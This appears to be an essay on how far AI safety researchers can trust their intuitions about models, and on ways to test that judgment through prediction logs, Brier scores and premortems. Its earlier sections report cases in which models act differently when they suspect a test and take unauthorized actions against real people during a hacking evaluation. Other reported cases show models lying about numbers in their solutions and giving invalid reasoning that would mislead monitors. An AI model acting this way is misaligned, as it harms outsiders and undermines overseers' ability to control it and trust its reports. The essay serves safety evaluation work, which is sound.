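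Evidence suggests that real models work this way to some degree. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap, the model cheated. On peralice's benchmark of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, though the two seemed to lie and overclaim at similar rates. So Fable 5.2, the newer model, was much better in the situations that most resembled a test of honesty, but perhaps not in others.

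Developers have begun to measure evaluation awareness, but readers still can't tell from these measurements how far to discount a good result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's figures for Mythos 5.2. An investigator using interpretability tools found signs in 43 percent of transcripts from automated audits that test awareness had shaped something the model chose to do. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A reader who knew only the third row of the example above would be in the same position.

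### What models say and what they do

In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorization against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The testers were professional evaluators of AI models, but Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying that the behavior occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had not been clear to the testers that a model with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to do such things.

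Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, so most runs would have given researchers no warning. Someone who picked five runs at random and read them carefully would have had a 29 percent chance of seeing none of the nine.

To study why this had happened, the institute's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They paused the task just before a harmful step and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include more and more evidence that its target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered that going ahead would harm a real person and exceed its instructions,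 but when allowed to continue, it went ahead just as often.

Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested frequently acted against their own stated judgment. The size of the gap depended partly on the question. When the team asked only whether the person was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch. The team suggests that alignment training may generalize differently to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without knowing more about the training.

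This matters for intuition because conversation is the easiest way to get to know a model. Perez's routine starts with conversation, which is a sensible way to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing. But a researcher who has had thousands of conversations with a model has practiced predicting its answers, and in this study its answers were a poor guide to what it would do hours into a hard task. The researcher would feel they knew the model equally well in both settings, much as Kahneman felt he knew the officer candidates he interviewed.

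Models' self-reports are sometimes accurate. Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment because their models rated themselves as poorly aligned, and those ratings were accurate. A cue that is accurate for one model and misleading for another is useful only to someone who knows which case applies.

The model's written reasoning is a better source than its answers, but it can also mislead. In the runs where models went ahead, they explicitly considered real-world harm only 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often argued, for reasons the institute judged clearly invalid, that the people involved were simulated. A reader who accepted this reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving acceptably in an exercise. Automated monitors can be misled in the same way. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident of its own, in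 which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions seem justified.

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never went ahead in these experiments. After reading its transcripts, the institute's researchers thought the improvement might come partly from the model suspecting an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the improvement to credit to better training. Both groups had access to unredacted transcripts and discussed their findings with each other, so expert teams can agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether it has become safer.

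### When staff opinion decides

Impressions like these already influence important decisions. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 describes how the company decided that the model couldn't yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. If it could, it would have needed stricter safeguards. Most of the automated tests for this ability had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

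The survey asked about ability, not alignment, but like an overall safety assessment, it relied on people who worked with the model every day to sum up what they had seen. They had good feedback on part of the question, because an engineer who gives a model a week-long project finds out whether it can finish. They had no feedback on what three months of better tools would add. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30 percent to 700 percent. Differences in their jobs explain some of this range, but probably not all of it.

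A randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a reason to distrust such estimates. In 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent, and afterward they thought it had reduced it by 20 percent. AI had actually increased their working time by 19 percent.

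These developers had years of experience, and they could tell within hours whether the code for each task worked. But they never saw how long the same task would have taken if they had made the opposite choice about using AI, and they still judged whether AI had helped. Feedback can be rapid and unequivocal on one question and still leave out the comparison needed to answer a related one. Someone who feels that a safety method has made a model more trustworthy has the same problem unless they can also examine a model trained without it.

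In METR's February 2026 update, returning developers from the original study worked an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers declined to submit tasks that they would have had to do without AI, but it thought the tools had probably become more helpful since early 2025. The slowdown in the original trial is therefore out of date, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still the best measurement of how wrong experienced users can be about a model's effect on their work.

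### What close reading has caught

Researchers who trust their reading of models can point to real discoveries. In one of the best documented, the researcher's first impression was wrong and a closer look corrected it. When peralice first ran the benchmark of traps on Fable 5.2, the model cheated so rarely that peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. The automated grader had marked a few runs as cheating, but when peralice skimmed them, the grader seemed to be wrong, judging by what the model said about its work. A closer look showed that the model was lying. The numbers it claimed to have used in its solutions differed slightly from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

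The quick impression was based on the model's account of its work. Comparing that account with the code led to the correct verdict, which required no special intuition, only the decision to check. Similarly, in the emergent misalignment work, Betley's team treated a strange answer as a reason to run an experiment. In both cases, a researcher's hunch was valuable because it could be tested against something other than the model's own words.

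Reading transcripts also corrected an assumption in the institute's study. People who read them by hand noticed a cue that a table of attack rates would not have shown, and they suspected that Opus 5.5 behaved well partly because it recognized a test. Järviniemi and colleagues then found across 100 simulated scenarios that more recent Anthropic models did show more awareness of alignment tests.

But UK AISI's security team discovered the original incident by noticing unusual data leaving the institute's systems, not by reading, and the investigation started from there, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. A model that leaves no such trace would have to be caught another way.

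Scale is the other difficulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-assisted search through about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real outside systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a whole set of relevant transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light only when staff were assembling records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

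No group of people could have read even the 9.2 million. Researchers who read only what an automated reviewer flags will get plenty of practice at judging whether the flags are right, but almost none at recognizing what the reviewer misses. To estimate how much a monitor misses, UK AISI tested one that it uses to detect cheating against examples that people had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

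## How a researcher's judgment can be tested and trained

UK AISI could estimate how much its monitor missed because it had examples with known answers. Colleagues can check a researcher's intuition similarly, as long as the researcher commits to a judgment before anyone knows the answer. AI research rarely requires this. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), the field's publication venues don't require preregistration, in which researchers publicly state their predictions before running an experiment. Readers therefore can't easily tell a prediction from an explanation that a researcher thought of after seeing the result, and often the researcher can't either.

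### Keeping a prediction log

Researchers in other fields say that preregistration can add stress and lengthen projects, though they still recommend it. A prediction log is a lighter form of preregistration. Before each run, the researcher writes down a possible outcome and its probability, such as "the new data will cut sycophancy by at least 10 points, 80 percent", and afterward records whether it happened. *Fatebook for Slack* announces a tool for keeping such a log in a team's chat. Everyone in the channel can add a forecast, and the tool reminds whoever posted the prediction to record the outcome and gives each person a score.

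The predicted outcome has to be one the researcher can't reinterpret later. In 2023 Alex Turner led a MATS team that recorded individual predictions during an interpretability project, partly to guard against hindsight bias. The team was studying a network that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and Turner posted the questions so that readers could make predictions too. One question was whether a simple classifier could recover the cheese's position from activity halfway through the network with more than 70 percent accuracy. One reader put the probability at 60 percent and another at 70 percent.

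Another question was whether the team would "conclude" that retraining the network was a more promising way to change its behavior than editing it. One reader asked what that meant, and the other wrote "conclude what you want" instead of a number. They were right to object, because researchers who predict their own conclusions can make the predictions come true. This is a milder version of the typhoid physician's mistake.

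Turner also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, because otherwise readers could have guessed from the announcement that the methods had worked. A log should likewise include every run, because a log of only the runs that seemed interesting can't show how well the researcher predicts ordinary ones.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score a log is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

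Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability given to prediction i, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a researcher logs five predictions:

| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
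|---|---|---|---|
| New data cut sycophancy by at least 10 points | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| The effect also appears in a larger model | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| A classifier detects lies with 90% accuracy | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| The math score falls by at least 5 points | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |
| Rewording the prompt changes refusals by at least 5 points | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |

The errors add up to 0.79, so the Brier score is 0.79 / 5, or 0.158. Suppose 40 percent of the researcher's earlier predictions came true. Someone who knew only this base rate and always said 40 percent would have an error of 0.36 on each of the two outcomes that happened and 0.16 on each of the three that didn't, for a score of 0.24.

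The researcher did better, but five predictions are too few to mean much. If the first one had failed, its error would have been 0.64 instead of 0.04, and the researcher would have scored 0.278, worse than the base-rate forecaster's 0.20.

The Brier score also gives people no reason to exaggerate. If an outcome's true chance is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

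The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when p equals q. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true chance.

The base rate is a much fairer comparison than a coin flip. In Chen and colleagues' tests of whether training data would cause misalignment, it did so in only about 22 percent of cases. Always predicting 22 percent would score about 0.17, so a researcher who scored 0.20 would beat a coin flip but do worse than someone who gave the base rate every time without looking at the data.

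Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, reported in 2022 that its staff's 743 predictions had a Brier score of 0.217, where lower is better and chance would score 0.250. The staff were reasonably well calibrated but overconfident when they gave probabilities of 90 percent or more. But if fewer than about 32 percent or more than about 68 percent of the predictions came true, always stating the base rate would have scored at least as well.

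Researchers can also compare their forecasts with those of a colleague who has spent five minutes reading only the plan. If theirs are no better, their feel for the project isn't improving their forecasts. *rTaste* (2026) made a similar comparison with AI agents that designed experiments and forecast the results. The agents scored 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for the base rate. But a model that saw only the original paper and the written plans forecast about as well as the agents, and the average forecast of six such outside judges scored 0.179.

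### How many predictions it takes

Suppose a researcher predicts which of two results will occur and is right 60 percent of the time in the long run. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this from guessing, with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the log needs about

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

independent predictions. Greater skill shows up sooner:

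| True hit rate | Predictions needed | At ten experiments a week | At three project choices a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | about 5 months | about 65 years |
| 70% | 47 | about 5 weeks | about 16 years |
| 80% | 20 | 2 weeks | about 7 years |

A researcher with modest skill at both running experiments and choosing projects can therefore find out within a year how good they are at experiments, but could retire without knowing how good they are at choosing projects.

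The real times are longer, because experiments in one project aren't independent. The same bug or mistaken theory can spoil dozens of predictions at once. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of predictions per project and ρ is the correlation between successes within a project. With 50 predictions per project and a correlation of only 0.1, the multiplier is 5.9. The researcher would need about 1,145 predictions, which would take a little over two years at ten a week.

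Predicting the results of colleagues' experiments gives a researcher more cases to test their judgment on, and these cases don't share the researcher's own bugs. If two people predict the same experiments, their records are easier to compare because some of the luck affects both equally. Olah's exercises provide more cases for testing judgment about which projects to choose. A researcher can also record whether they reach milestones within a project, such as reproducing an effect within two weeks, but these test whether the work goes to plan more than whether it was worth doing.

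In autumn 2025, the AI safety startup Geodesic announced in *AI Safety Research Futarchy* that it would use prediction markets to collect forecasts about whole projects and choose among nine proposals for a training program. Traders bet on what would happen if Geodesic chose a given project, and it planned to run the most promising proposal in each of three groups. Geodesic said research has no clear single measure of success, so the bets were about whether a project would lead to a well-liked LessWrong post, a paper, acceptance at a top conference, or ten citations within a year.

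These outcomes measure attention more than safety. They also arrive slowly. If a project began in December 2025 and its paper was uploaded nine months later, the paper's citations would be counted until September 2027. Traders also never find out whether a rejected proposal would have done better, because bets on rejected proposals don't count.

For an overall safety assessment there may be no outcomes to log, but colleagues can still test whether a researcher is consistent. Kahneman and Klein note that people who see the same case on two occasions often reach different conclusions. A team could ask a researcher to judge the same set of yes-or-no cases twice, months apart. If the two verdicts match on a share c of the cases, the researcher's accuracy can be at most

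(1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2.

The formula that linked two judges' agreement to their accuracy also sets an upper limit on one judge's accuracy, based on how often they repeat their own verdicts. Someone who repeats their verdict 68 percent of the time can be right at most 80 percent of the time. Remembering earlier answers makes people repeat themselves more, which only raises the limit. The test can expose poor judgment, but a researcher who makes the same mistake every time would pass it.

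### Forecasts that AI teams have published

Some teams have begun to publish their predictions. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* reports that its researchers got only about 40 percent of their predictions fully right. The scoring marked each prediction as right, partly right or wrong, so it measured accuracy but not calibration.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports twelve coauthors' estimates, made before the experiments, of the chance that an AI agent would write a paper that met their highest standard. Two said 10 percent or less, nine gave answers between 20 and 60 percent, and one said 95 percent. If the agent failed, the Brier error would be about 0.90 for the person who said 95 percent and 0.01 for someone who said 10 percent. Estimates this far apart can't all have been well calibrated, but a single outcome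 couldn't show who had better judgment.

The most thorough example tests a forecasting method instead of people. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing hateful content or deceiving users about its use of tools. They took real conversations with earlier models, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and used another model to count the misbehavior. After the release, they counted misbehavior in GPT-5.4's real conversations the same way.

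The team had preregistered the hypothesis that this method would beat assuming that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but it didn't win overall, because its average score was no better. Among the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better on 8 of 11. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and there were 35.2.

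Williams and colleagues also published their corrections. They revised the forecasts after the release, but before looking at the outcomes. They later found they had recorded one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made their method look better. Researchers who believe they know how the next model will behave could forecast the same 20 rates and try to beat the same baseline.

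Keeping a log may not by itself improve anyone's forecasts. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), AI agents wrote down a range for each score before running their code. The scores fell inside the range only 32 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the version of the agent, and the agents' calibration never improved during a run. A version that made no predictions got equally good results. People may learn more from their mistakes than these agents did. In the geopolitical forecasting tournaments Tetlock helped run, less than an hour of training in probability improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent. Still, there is a stronger case for using a log to test judgment than to train it.

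### Finding the cues behind a judgment

A log can show that a researcher's unease about experiments is usually justified, but not what causes it. An interviewer can look for the cause using cognitive task analysis, the method that uncovered the neonatal nurses' cues. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can't reliably explain their own decisions, so the interviewer asks about a particular incident instead of general rules.

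In the version used with the nurses, the interviewer goes through the incident several times. The expert first tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then works out a timeline and marks the moments when the expert's view changed. For each moment, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen next and what else they considered. In the final pass, the interviewer asks what the expert would have done if the facts had been different, or what a newcomer would have missed.

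Suppose a researcher distrusted a result two days before a colleague found a bug. An interview might reveal that the researcher had noticed an unusually smooth training curve, or that two unrelated tests had improved by the same amount. That these cues indicate a flaw is only a hypothesis. To test it, a team would need people to look for the cues in other experiments, some sound and some flawed, without knowing which were which. Auditing games could supply cases with known answers.

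The team would also have to include false alarms, which people rarely remember as incidents. A researcher may recall 20 times when unease led them to a bug, while the log lists 80 more when nothing was wrong. In that case, there was a bug only 20 percent of the time the researcher felt uneasy. Unease would still be a useful warning if 5 percent of all experiments had bugs, but the interviews alone would have made it look almost infallible.

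For overall safety assessments, interviewers could still ask what makes an experienced researcher uneasy about a model, but they couldn't test the answers this way.

### Premortems and second estimates

Kahneman and Klein both liked the premortem, a method Klein devised to reduce overconfidence. A team describes its plan and then imagines that it has failed disastrously. Everyone takes two minutes to write down all the reasons why it failed, and a facilitator collects the reasons one person at a time, starting with the leader. People think of more criticisms when they treat a failure as certain. The exercise also makes it acceptable to voice doubts that team members tend to suppress once an organization has committed to a plan.

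A team about to approve a model that has passed all ten studies could imagine that the model later turned out to be scheming. Someone might then name an assumption that all the studies shared. The team could design an experiment to test that assumption and log a prediction of the result.

The evidence that premortems lower confidence is stronger than the evidence that they make people more accurate. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had students evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic, and a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. For example, lowering a team's 80 percent predictions to 60 percent will improve its Brier score if those predictions come true 60 percent of the time, but worsen it if they come true 80 percent of the time.

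The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a more structured way to combine several people's estimates. Each person first studies the question and gives a private estimate. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses why they differ. Each person gives a second private estimate, so nobody has to agree in public, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

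The Brier score of a group's average forecast is mathematically guaranteed to be no worse than the average of its members' scores. If two people say 90 and 50 percent and the event happens, their scores are 0.01 and 0.25 (lower is better), which average 0.13, while their average forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09. The group can still do worse than its best member, as it does here.

Discussion has no such guarantee, but it has helped in at least one test. In a 2018 study by Hemming and colleagues, 76 people in eight groups used the protocol to predict 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates almost always beat individuals' estimates, and the second round, which followed discussion, improved both. In TASTE, which measured agreement rather than accuracy, discussion seemed to help only on judgments that researchers felt strongly about. A safety team could easily run a better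 test by logging both rounds of estimates before each experiment and comparing their Brier scores.

### Checking judgment with a formula

A team that keeps a log can also test whether an algorithm, such as a formula or trained model, would predict better than its researchers. The most important of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using an algorithm is a reliable and measurable criterion, because nobody can fit or test the algorithm without one.

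Alignment research has such a criterion for some tasks. For small training experiments, it can be a benchmark score. In general machine learning, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had language models choose which of an AI agent's candidate solutions to run. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments first. With either kind of help, the agent matched its unaided 24-hour results in about 15 hours.

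Researchers can test their judgment about common kinds of misbehavior after release against OpenAI's counts, but the counts are only as reliable as the model that produces them. That model often needs to read the reasoning of the model it is checking to recognize deception. Judgment about rare disasters is even harder to test, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

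The criterion available for testing research taste is usually another person's opinion. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* analyzes an exercise in which 393 applicants to its summer 2026 program evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Their scores only weakly predicted which of them mentors would rank (area under the curve 0.63). Applicants flagged for misusing AI on the test averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top tier's average of 64.4. Mentors also seem to have known how applicants did on the test, which could have influenced the rankings. A formula fitted to these rankings would predict mentors' preferences rather than the success of applicants' projects.

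Goldberg's method fits a formula to a judge's ratings and doesn't require outcomes, so a team could apply it to a researcher's ratings of a hundred proposals. The formula would be more consistent than the researcher, but it would also copy any systematic mistake, and without outcomes the team couldn't tell whether it was more accurate.

Researchers also need enough similar cases, which they have for small experiments but not for decisions about releasing powerful models. They need an adequate list of variables, some of which they could find through cognitive task analysis. Conditions must also stay fairly stable, but a new model can behave in ways that no one would have predicted from earlier data.

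Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep supervising any algorithm that replaces judgment, but they cite evidence that operators become passive and less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions. Researchers can partly guard against this by writing down their own forecast before they look at the algorithm's. This keeps them in practice, and if a new model breaks the old pattern, they may be able to tell from the recorded forecasts that the algorithm has become less accurate than they are.
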